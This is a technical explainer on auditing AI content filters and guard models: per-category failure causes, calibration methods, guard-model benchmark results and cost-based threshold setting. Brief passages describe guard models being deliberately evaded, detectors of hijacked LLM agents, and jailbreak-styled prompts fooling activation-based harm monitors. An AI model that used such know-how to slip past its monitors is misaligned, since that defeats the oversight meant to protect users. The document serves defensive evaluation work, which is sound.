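An auditor can test whether the filter depends on vocabulary by having a writer reword threats that it catches, removing the explicit words but keeping the meaning. Other people then confirm that the new versions are still threats. If the scores drop sharply, the filter was relying on the explicit words.

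To do better on a weak category, the filter may need earlier messages in the conversation, or training examples that express the same intent in different words. A larger model won't necessarily help. In the results by harm type for Google's ShieldGemma, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters beat the one with 2 billion by less than 2% on average. If the decision depends on a fact outside the text, such as whether the sender knows the recipient, a person with access to that fact has to review the item.

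### Harmless text with harmful vocabulary

Relying on vocabulary also causes false alarms. Counter-speech quotes abuse to condemn it, and nurses ask about fatal doses. When harmless text like this gets high scores, the classifier is less able to distinguish harmful from harmless text in that category. Raising the threshold then reduces false alarms only by missing more harmful text.

*EGS* (2026), a safety system for educational chatbots, ranks keywords by risk. "Hate speech" and "having sex" can score high, but students also use them in ordinary questions about civics and health. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labeled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues blame unbalanced training data for errors like this. In one public data set, for example, 17 of the 21 texts containing "all immigrants" were hateful.

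OpenAI researchers tried to correct the problem with sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filled with a group of people for a hateful example and an object, such as "black blanket", for a harmless one. Adding 69,000 synthetic texts raised AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. This experiment supports the proposed cause, but the benefit wasn't consistent. When the researchers also used a training method meant to reduce differences between public data and OpenAI's traffic, the same texts lowered AUPRC for hate from 0.491 to 0.476. Without that method, the texts lowered AUPRC for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093.

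A classifier can have a low false-alarm rate even when harmful and harmless queries share vocabulary. In the medical benchmark, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

A much higher false-alarm rate on harmless text that resembles harmful text than on ordinary harmless text suggests that the classifier is reacting to particular words. Developers can confirm this by changing one word in a harmless sentence, such as replacing a group's name with the name of an object, and checking whether the score changes. They can then train the classifier on matched harmful and harmless examples. *BingoGuard* (2025), for instance, used harmless requests containing words like "kill", such as a sentence about a programmer killing a frozen process.

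Matched examples are less useful for reclaimed slurs, where the same sentence may be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that attitudes to reclaimed language vary within and between communities, and that automated moderation doesn't capture this variation. Developers can't label the examples until the policy specifies whose view counts.

### Scores that follow severity

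A classifier may give mild violations lower scores than severe ones even if the policy forbids both. A category made up mostly of mild violations would then have a high miss rate under a shared threshold, even though the classifier ranks that category's items correctly.

*BingoGuard* provides the most direct evidence. Its creators had language models rewrite harmful chatbot answers at four levels of severity, and people checked the results. For privacy violations, the levels run from general discussion to instructions that a reader could act on. The share of answers that each model flagged was:

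| Severity | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | GPT-4o | BingoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (mildest) | 10.2% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 19.3% |
| Level 2 | 46.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 75.2% |
| Level 3 | 77.3% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| Level 4 | 75.3% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% |

Some of the misses at level 1 probably come from differences in policy. Including that level when training BingoGuard to give safe or unsafe verdicts hurt results on other benchmarks, possibly because those benchmarks' policies treat such answers as safe, so the team left it out.

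*BingoGuard* also reports that the probability of the word "unsafe" is only weakly related to severity, and that Llama Guard 3's average exceeds 0.9 at every level. That average presumably covers only the answers the model flagged, because the table shows it flagging only 10% of level 1 answers, too few for an average above 0.9 across all of them. If so, the finding shows that scores don't closely follow severity among flagged answers, but leaves open whether mild answers fall below the threshold because they are mild.

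The share of training examples at each level could also explain the pattern. The team suspects that another guard model, WildGuard, does best at level 3 because most of its training examples are at levels 3 and 4. BingoGuard catches many more level 2 answers than Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model and prompt format but different training data.

The rewritten answers are evidence that severity has an effect within a subject, but it is still an inference that severity explains the gaps between categories. Kang and colleagues found that guard models were harder to deliberately evade in high-severity categories, but those categories also differ in other ways.

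An auditor can recognise this cause when a category has a high AUC but also a high miss rate, and the missed items score below the threshold but above the look-alikes. The auditor can also check whether the gap in miss rates shrinks when comparing items of similar severity across categories. If the classifier reliably ranks violations above look-alikes, the category needs a lower threshold. If mild violations score no higher than look-alikes, the developer has to add mild examples to the training data.

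| Cause | Sign | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | The filter misses plain violations, and recall rises as examples are added | Collect realistic examples or give rare ones more weight | Experiments, though none isolates frequency |
| Harm outside the policy | Recall is close to the false-alarm rate, and AUC is near 0.5 | Add the category to the policy, instructions and training data | An experiment with added examples, and near-chance results for missing categories |
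| Labellers who disagree | People split on the texts that the filter gets wrong | Write more precise rules and relabel | One experiment on hateful and offensive posts; otherwise agreement figures |
| Harm that depends on context | Scores collapse when a writer removes explicit words but keeps the meaning | Supply the context, vary the wording in training, or use human review | A word-removal experiment; otherwise correlations |
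| Harmless text with harmful vocabulary | False alarms are much more common on look-alikes than on ordinary text | Train on matched harmful and harmless examples | An experiment with mixed results |
| Scores that follow severity | AUC is high, but mild violations fall below the threshold | Lower the threshold for the category | Rewritten answers within subjects; an inference between categories |

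## Checking what a score means in each category

Choosing a threshold for one category is easier if the operator knows how likely an item with a given score is to be harmful. A filter is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 70 of every 100 items scored 0.7 are harmful. A filter with an AUC of 1.0 ranks every harmful item above every harmless one, but its scores can still be useless as probabilities.

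A filter's scores can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in every category. Suppose that, at a score of 0.7, text about threats is harmful 90% of the time and text about weapons only 50% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each, 70% of the combined texts are harmful, so the scores look perfectly calibrated.

### How errors cancel

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual check. Adapted to a filter, it has the auditor sort labelled items into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of items that are harmful. A plot of the two is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated filter's points lie on its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of items:

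$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{harmful share}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

Here is a filter's record on 500 texts about weapons and 500 about threats:

| Average score in band | Texts per category | Weapons, harmful | Threats, harmful | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 82% | 98% | 90% |

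The pooled ECE is zero, but the ECE in each category is about 0.10, because the scores are too high for weapons and too low for threats. When the same bands are used, the pooled ECE can be far below the weighted average of the category ECEs, but never above it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the ECE of the worst group, calculated within that group, so that the total doesn't hide a small group's errors.

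Each category in this table must include both violations and harmless texts that resemble them. If an auditor looked only at real threats, all of them would be harmful at every score, and a correct score of 0.7 would count as an error of 0.3. Each category therefore has to be defined by subject, such as all text that mentions violence against a particular person.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned this stronger demand into a formal one, which they call multicalibration. They start from a collection of groups that a program can recognise from the data alone, without knowing the outcome. For every group $S$ in the collection and every score $v$, the share of positives must be within a small tolerance $\alpha$ of the score:

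$$\bigl|\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score}=v,\ \text{item in } S) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

The groups can overlap, so a threat that contains a racial slur can belong to two of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with fairness to groups of people, such as loan applicants, but the definition also works for texts grouped by subject. They prove that adjusting an existing predictor's outputs can achieve multicalibration without increasing its squared error. The adjustment requires more labelled examples as the smallest group shrinks, so rare harms are the hardest to calibrate.

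A filter can be calibrated in every category and still have a higher miss rate in some than in others. In an example from the same paper, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But a rule that predicts rain above 50% would catch every rainy day in the first city and miss every one in the second. A calibrated filter with one threshold can likewise miss the harmful texts in a category where they are hard to tell apart from harmless ones.

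Errors can also cancel inside a category. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated test that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, although 100% of one subgroup and 20% of another have it. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the grouping loss, and reports finding it in existing image and language models, especially on data unlike the training data. In the weapons and threats example, replacing the shared 0.7 with 0.5 and 0.9 would reduce the average squared error in that band from 0.21 to 0.17, which a pooled calibration check can't detect. Threats with and without slurs may need the same comparison.

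### Recalibrating each category

To correct the scores, the auditor splits each category's labelled texts in two, fits a new mapping from scores to probabilities on one part, and draws the reliability diagram again on the other. Guo and colleagues describe three common mappings. Two of them work on the logit of the score, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and turn the result back into a probability with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

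| Method | New score | What the auditor fits |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$ | One number, $T$ |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az+b)$ | Two numbers, $a$ and $b$ |
| Isotonic regression | The best-fitting step function that never decreases | The height and position of every step |

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. Changing the temperature can therefore correct scores that are too extreme in both directions, but not scores that are too low throughout. For the threats in the table, the best temperature is about 0.95, which changes a score of 0.7 only to 0.71. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down. With an $a$ of about 1.2 and a $b$ of about 0.8, it changes 0.7 to 0.87, close to the observed 90%. It overshoots in the next band down, giving 0.58 where 50% of the texts are harmful. Isotonic regression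 would match all four bands exactly, including any sampling error in them.

The more numbers a method fits, the more labelled texts it needs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) puts the usual requirement for Platt scaling and isotonic regression at 20–50% of the size of the training set. Few operators could label that many texts for every harm. A test described below shows that a temperature can be useful with 100 examples. Isotonic regression is riskier with small samples because each step may rest on only a few texts. If 10 of the 20 texts in a step are harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If a category has only a few dozen labelled texts, the data may support fitting only the shift $b$.

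Sampling by score band reduces the number of labels needed here, as it does when estimating recall. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, suggest taking extra texts from bands where traffic is sparse. This leaves the harmful share at each score unchanged, as long as the choice within each band is random. Sampling by label, for example by collecting equal numbers of threats and look-alikes, changes that share and requires the correction in the next part.

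#### What recalibration changes

Applying a strictly increasing mapping to a category's scores keeps its texts in the same order. The same combinations of miss and false alarm rates remain achievable, so the mapping can't fix weak detection. Isotonic regression can remove some of these combinations because it can give the same new score to texts whose original scores differed.

Different mappings for different categories do change the order between categories. Suppose reviewers can handle 300 of the 1,000 texts in the earlier table. By the original scores, they get all 200 texts from the top band and 100 from the next, half of them from each category. By the recalibrated scores, they get the top two bands of threats and only the top band of weapons texts:

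| | Original scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts among the 300 | 250 | 270 |
| Recall on threats | 53% | 70% |
| Recall on weapons | 62% | 48% |

Reviewers find 20 more harmful texts, but the filter now misses more weapons violations. If those are more dangerous, the operator may prefer the original order, or give weapons a lower threshold that reflects the harm of missing them. As with separate thresholds, the operator first needs a way to tell which category a text belongs to.

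### When harmful items are rarer than in the test set

Many test sets are about half harmful, and scores calibrated on them are far too high for ordinary traffic. If $\pi$ is the base rate in the test set and $\pi'$ the one in traffic, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If half the items in the test set are harmful but only 1 in 1,000 in traffic are, the formula divides those odds by 999, and the probability falls to about 0.9%. An item would need a score above 0.999 to be more likely harmful than not, and an interface that rounds to two decimals would show that score as 1.00. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts the same amount from every score, here about 6.9. Each category needs its own shift because it has its own base rate. For a category with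 a base rate of 1 in 100 in traffic, the same score of 0.9 would become 8.3%.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless items differ between the test and traffic, and that scores within each group are distributed the same way in both. This assumption easily fails for harmless items because of look-alikes. If the harmless items in the test were all look-alikes, but only 2% of harmless traffic resembles them and the rest never scores near 0.9, a text that scores 0.9 in traffic has about a 31% probability of being harmful. The correction should then use the harmful share among texts on the category's subject, about 1 in 21, as the base rate instead of the harmful share in all traffic.

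Wu and Resnick contrast this assumption with one in which the harmful share at each score stays the same while the mix of scores changes, so the operator should not correct the probabilities. The choice matters when tracking the amount of harmful content. Assuming that each class keeps its scores exaggerates changes in the scores and can give estimates of 0% or 100%, while assuming a constant harmful share at each score understates them. Wu and Resnick applied both approaches to Perspective API scores for news comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and got a range of estimates for each platform and week. A more accurate classifier gives a narrower range. An operator can test whether each class has kept its scores by labelling a random sample of live items that scored around 0.9 and comparing the harmful share with the corrected figure.

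### Calibration studies of guard models

Studies of guard models usually measure the filter's confidence in its own verdict instead of its harm score. A harm score of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe" and goes into the same band as a score of 0.9, so errors can cancel in another way. If items scored 0.9 are harmful 80% of the time and items scored 0.1 are never harmful, a band with equal numbers of each has 90% confidence and 90% correct verdicts, although both scores are 0.1 too high. An auditor who wants to set thresholds should therefore check the harm score itself.

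*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad audit of calibration, covering nine guard models and twelve data sets. Average expected calibration error ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and from 11% to 28% on responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts, more than their accuracy justified.

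Expected calibration error (ECE) also varied widely by data set. WildGuard's ECE was 5% on XSTest and 34% on OpenAI's moderation data. Llama Guard's highest ECE, 68%, was on a set that contains only harmful prompts, where ECE mostly measures how far the scores fall below 1.

A temperature fitted on one data set did not always suit another. On prompts from WildGuardMix, a temperature fitted on XSTest reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix reduced it to 19.9%. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the XSTest temperature raised the error from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the better-matched one lowered it to 8.6%. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, which measures how strongly a model favours "safe" when given a blank input and corrects for that. It helped most models on prompts but raised WildGuard's average error from 14%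 to 24%.

Newer models have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guard models, including its own LLaDA-Guard, on seven data sets. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average AUPRC, so it ranked items well, but its ECE ranged from 0.03 on one data set to 0.27 on another. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 0.09, and still ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. Both studies report calibration by data set and not by harm category, so they show that a score's meaning depends on the kind of text, but not how much of the variation comes from the type of harm.

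### Safety-Flag: errors, confidence and human review

*Safety-Flag*, released in July 2026, compares general-purpose language models with guard models on the same items. It takes about 200 items from each of seven public data sets, roughly half of them harmful, and keeps the original labels. As a check, two language models relabelled 150 items, and their labels mostly matched the originals (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87).

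The six general-purpose models chose between A ("flag") and B ("do not flag"). The benchmark measures confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. The last two columns below give the share of wrong verdicts before and after human reviewers take over the half of the items on which the model is least confident.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Errors on all items | Errors on most confident half |
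|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.125 | 0.038 | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.194 | 0.051 | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.198 | 0.035 | 26% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46% | 33% |

Of the two weakest models, Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones. Calculated as before, d′ is about 1.2 for OLMo and only 0.4 for Llama. A lower threshold could reduce OLMo's misses to about 28%, but it would raise the false-alarm rate to the same level. No threshold would make Llama a good filter on these items.

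Some of the imbalance comes from the format of the question. When the tester swapped the letters assigned to the two answer options, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. After the same swap, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in a set of moral judgements to missing 2%, but it flagged 73% of the acceptable ones. An operator who changes a prompt's answer format therefore has to measure the errors and the calibration again.

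#### Overconfidence and its repair

On average the models were 94% confident and 74% correct. Fitting one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so a score of 0.99 from Llama becomes about 0.62. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold stay the same, and Llama still flags 85% of harmless items. An operator using a threshold of 0.8 would have to convert it along with the scores, or the filter would flag much less.

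These temperatures suit a mix of seven sources in which half the items are harmful. Traffic with few harmful items would also need the base-rate correction, and a single temperature per model doesn't remove differences between sources. Before scaling, OLMo's ECE was 0.04 on one data set and 0.45 on another. Its pooled ECE of 0.127 is lower than the seven-set average of 0.172, probably because some errors cancel when the sets are pooled, although small samples also inflate the ECEs of the individual sets. For most of the other models, the pooled and average ECEs are nearly equal because they are overconfident on every data set, so their errors don't cancel.

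#### Sending unsure items to people

Human review of the half of items on which the models were least confident lowered the average error rate on the remaining items from 26% to 15%. All six models did better than they would have with a random half reviewed, but the gain depended on whether a model was less confident when it was wrong. Using one temperature per model doesn't change these results, because it keeps the items in the same order of confidence.

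Confidence was not always comparable between data sets. When reviewers took the least confident half of each data set instead of working from a single pooled queue, the remaining error rate was 19% rather than 25% for OLMo, and 30% rather than 33% for Llama. The pooled queue worked slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B. An operator who sends uncertain items to reviewers could run the same comparison by harm category before choosing one queue or several.

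#### Guard models outside their policies

The four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33%, and were better calibrated, but two of them missed much more harmful content. The comparison leaves out the moral judgements, which content filters aren't built to make.

| Guard model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
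| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. The results for WildGuard and Aegis are partly inflated because each model was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets.

#### What the errors cost

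Which model is best depends on how common harmful items are and how much a miss costs. *Safety-Flag* combines the two in a formula for the average cost per item, where $\pi$ is the base rate and a miss costs $\lambda$ times as much as a false alarm:

$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \pi\,\lambda \times \text{miss rate}$$

Among the six general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error in most of the combinations tested. OLMo's is lowest when 1% of items are harmful, even if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and when up to 10% are harmful if both errors count equally. Gemma's is lowest only when half of the items are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm.

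The comparison leaves out the option of having no filter. Flagging nothing gives an expected loss of $\pi\lambda$ per item, which is lower than OLMo's in every combination where OLMo does best among the models. For example, if 1% of items are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the expected loss per item is 0.15 with OLMo and 0.10 with no filter. OLMo's false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary traffic than on these test items, which would reduce its loss. The calculation also fixes every model's threshold at 0.5, and when harmful items are this rare, a higher threshold could produce far fewer false alarms.

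## Setting thresholds when costs and base rates differ

With calibrated scores, an operator knows how likely an item is to be harmful but still has to choose a threshold for filtering it. That threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. If the filter returns only a raw score, the threshold also depends on how common the harm is.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose an item has a probability $p$ of being harmful, a false alarm costs $C_{FA}$ and a miss costs $C_M$. Flagging the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, because the flag is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

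$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every item with more than a 20% probability of being harmful, even though most items just above that threshold are harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold from a table of four costs, because correct decisions can also have costs. $C_M$ is therefore the extra cost of passing a harmful item instead of flagging it, and $C_{FA}$ is the extra cost of flagging a harmless item instead of passing it.

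A threshold based on the raw costs of errors can differ greatly from one based on how much more each error costs than the correct decision. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives published costs for lead-poisoning tests. A missed case costs \$6,159, but a correctly diagnosed one still costs \$4,361, so the miss adds only \$1,798. A false alarm costs \$168 and a correct all-clear \$63, a difference of \$105. The threshold is therefore 105 / (105 + 1,798), or 5.5%. Using the raw costs of the two errors would give 2.7%.

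An operator can also count the same harm twice. Swets and colleagues' formula adds the benefit of a correct detection to the cost of a miss. If the operator enters the injury that a flag prevents as both the benefit of a detection and the cost of a miss, $C_M$ doubles.

Many filters return a score that isn't a probability. The operator then needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful items get a given score than harmless ones do. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives the odds that the item is harmful, so with a base rate of $\pi$ the same rule becomes

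$$\frac{f(\text{score} \mid \text{harmful})}{f(\text{score} \mid \text{harmless})} > \beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), and Green and Swets used it in their 1966 book to work out where a person in a perception experiment should set their threshold.

The best threshold can depend heavily on the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel consider a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1 and assume that a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. At the prevalence they use for the United States, 1 in 2,000, the test at its best threshold catches about 14% of cases and flags about 2% of healthy people. At the prevalence in Zambia's Lusaka province in 2009, about 1 in 115, the best threshold is lower, and the test catches 96% of cases and flags 78% of healthy people.

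Test makers have ignored differences in base rates. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when doctors began testing people. Even with constant costs, the best β would have ranged from about 3,000 for low-risk blood donors to nearly 1 for visitors at methadone clinics. The operator of a content filter makes the same mistake by applying a threshold chosen for public posts to a crisis chat service.

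### Counting the base rate only once

A probability calibrated on live traffic already reflects the base rate, so the operator should set the threshold from the cost ratio alone. Suppose self-harm instructions make up 0.1% of traffic and a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The probability threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. An operator who applied the base-rate odds again would set the threshold at 83%, and a filter with a d′ of 2 would then miss 99.9% of the instructions.

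The reverse mistake is to apply the 0.5% threshold to scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful. The same filter would then flag 95% of harmless items.

If scores are calibrated in every category, only different costs are a reason to set different thresholds. With raw scores, different base rates can also be a reason.

Poor calibration can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen threshold. In a medical screening example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold should be one third. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to one third reduces the expected cost by 17.4%. But an overconfident model estimates a true risk of 40% as 23%, which is below the new threshold, and the saving disappears.

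Overconfidence can also make scores too high. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/6. But a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to only 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, so an operator who applied 1/6 to the raw scores would flag far more comments than intended.

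When a classifier ranks items well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan advises finding the threshold by trial. The operator tries each possible threshold on labelled data, weights the two error rates by their costs and by the base rate in traffic, and keeps the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The operator then needs fresh data for the final test. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) chose its thresholds on the evaluation set itself, and so calls the resulting values exploratory.

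### Three categories with the same detectability

In this example, harmless scores have an average of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2 in every category. The likelihood ratio at a score of $x$ is then $e^{2x-2}$, and setting it equal to β gives a threshold of

$$x = 1 + \frac{\ln \beta}{2}$$

The costs below are invented, with one false alarm as the unit.

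| | Base rate | Cost of a miss | β | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 5% | 1 | 19 | 2.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 0.040 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.1% | 200 | 5.0 | 1.80 | 42% | 3.6% | 0.120 |
| Mass-casualty weapons | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.317 |

The profanity filter's threshold is correct for these error weights, although an auditor who saw only the miss rates might think the filter was broken. Catching more profanity would annoy more harmless users than it would spare others from seeing it. The self-harm result is more concerning. Even when a miss counts as much as 200 false alarms, the threshold with the lowest total weighted error lets through 42% of self-harm instructions, because harmless items outnumber them by 999 to 1.

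Suppose the three categories have equal traffic and the operator must use one threshold for all of them. The best threshold is 1.43, which misses 28% of harmful items and flags 7.6% of harmless ones in every category. The total cost is about 21% higher than with separate thresholds.

Profanity has the largest relative increase in average cost, from 0.040 to 0.087 under the best common threshold. Passing everything would give an average cost of only 0.050, so the operator would do better not to filter profanity at all than to use that threshold.

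### When the best threshold is still unworkable

Out of a million items screened for mass-casualty weapons, 10 are harmful. The filter catches about 8 of them and also flags about 159,000 harmless items, so only one flag in roughly 19,000 is correct. The formula selects this threshold because it weights each miss 100,000 times as heavily as a false alarm. No review team could work through that many flags, and few operators would block 16% of harmless requests.

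Real detectors have the same problem at much higher base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

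Swets and colleagues cite an extreme case, a detector of explosives in luggage that caught 95% of bombs and flagged 5% of harmless bags. By one estimate, it would raise 5 million false alarms for every true detection in normal airport use.

A threshold can't solve this problem. A better detector might, but even with a d′ of 4, only about one in 2,300 of the weapons filter's flags would be a true case if it missed 2.3% of harmful items and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. A d′ of 4 is also hard to reach. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, collected d′ values for medical tests, lie detectors and weather forecasts. Most were between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more were rare.

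A second stage helps more. Suppose a slower check passes on 95% of the true cases that the first filter flags and only 1% of its false alarms. About one in 200 flags in the final queue is then a true case, and the two stages together catch 80% of the harmful items. The second stage also makes the first stage's false alarms less harmful. If a first-stage flag leads only to another automatic check, a false alarm uses a fraction of a second of computing instead of blocking a user.

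### Rules that leave the costs unstated

Every threshold implies relative costs for misses and false alarms, though many teams set thresholds without naming any. Kaivanto and Steel describe how to work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it. The number of false alarms that one miss is worth equals the base-rate odds against harm divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold. They add that people may not have chosen the threshold on the basis of these costs.

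The next table does this for the three categories above. The last column gives the total cost at equal traffic, divided by the total under the separate cost-based thresholds.

| Rule | Implied cost of a profanity miss | Of a self-harm miss | Of a weapons miss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs as stated | 1 | 200 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| 5% false alarms in each category | 5 | 280 | 28,000 | 1.3 |
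| Maximum of recall minus false-alarm rate | 19 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 |
| At most 10% misses in each category | 33 | 1,800 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| Maximum F1 in each category | 3 | 14 | 170 | 2.5 |
| Calibrated probability above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

Unlike the ranking, the implied costs do not depend on the invented ones. An operator can read across a row and judge whether anyone would defend those numbers.

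#### A shared false-alarm budget

A team may know how many false alarms its reviewers or users will tolerate, but not how much damage each one does. Suppose each of the three categories has a million items and the team allows false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, about 29,500 in all. If the team splits this allowance evenly, the threshold is 2.33 in every category and the filter misses 63% of the harmful items in each.

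That split is wasteful. Count harm in units of one missed profane item. At the shared threshold, the last false alarm spent on profanity prevents 0.75 units of harm, the last one spent on self-harm 2.8, and the last one spent on weapons 14. The team should keep moving false alarms from profanity to weapons until the last one prevents equal harm in every category. If $h_c$ is the harm of a miss in category $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the base rate, the condition is

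$$h_c \times \frac{\pi_c}{1-\pi_c} \times \text{likelihood ratio at the threshold} = \mu \quad \text{for every category}$$

where μ is the same number throughout. Here it comes to about 6.6:

| | Threshold | False alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 3.41 | 300 | 92% |
| Self-harm instructions | 2.74 | 3,000 | 77% |
| Mass-casualty weapons | 1.94 | 26,200 | 48% |

This split produces as many false alarms as the even split, but 14% less total harm from misses. The condition is the same as the cost rule, with μ as the weight on a false alarm. By choosing this budget, the team has therefore treated one false alarm as 6.6 times as bad as a missed profane item. If the team finds that ratio absurd, or can't accept missing 48% of the weapons items, the budget is too small.

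A false-positive budget holds only for the kind of harmless text used to set it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity. With the threshold set on harmless prompts containing alarming words, one monitor flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

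#### A maximum miss rate

Regulators and safety teams often prefer to set a fixed miss rate. Scurich and colleagues point out that fixing either error rate avoids stating the relative costs of misses and false alarms. In the example, limiting misses to 10% means flagging about 24% of harmless items in every category, including profanity. If detectability varies across categories, the category that is hardest to detect produces the most false alarms.

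The detection rate can also fall below its target on new data. In the study of hijacked agents, another detector used a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% in the test.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes an extreme option, a "pessimistic" threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful item. This guarantees zero misses on the existing data, but the threshold depends entirely on one item, which may be mislabelled. It also gets stricter as more harmful items are collected. For a filter with a d′ of 2, setting the threshold at the lowest of 100 harmful scores would typically produce a false-alarm rate near 69%, and the lowest of 1,000 would produce one near 89%. The filter can still miss new harmful items. If they resemble the first 100, about 1 in 101 will score below the threshold set from those 100.

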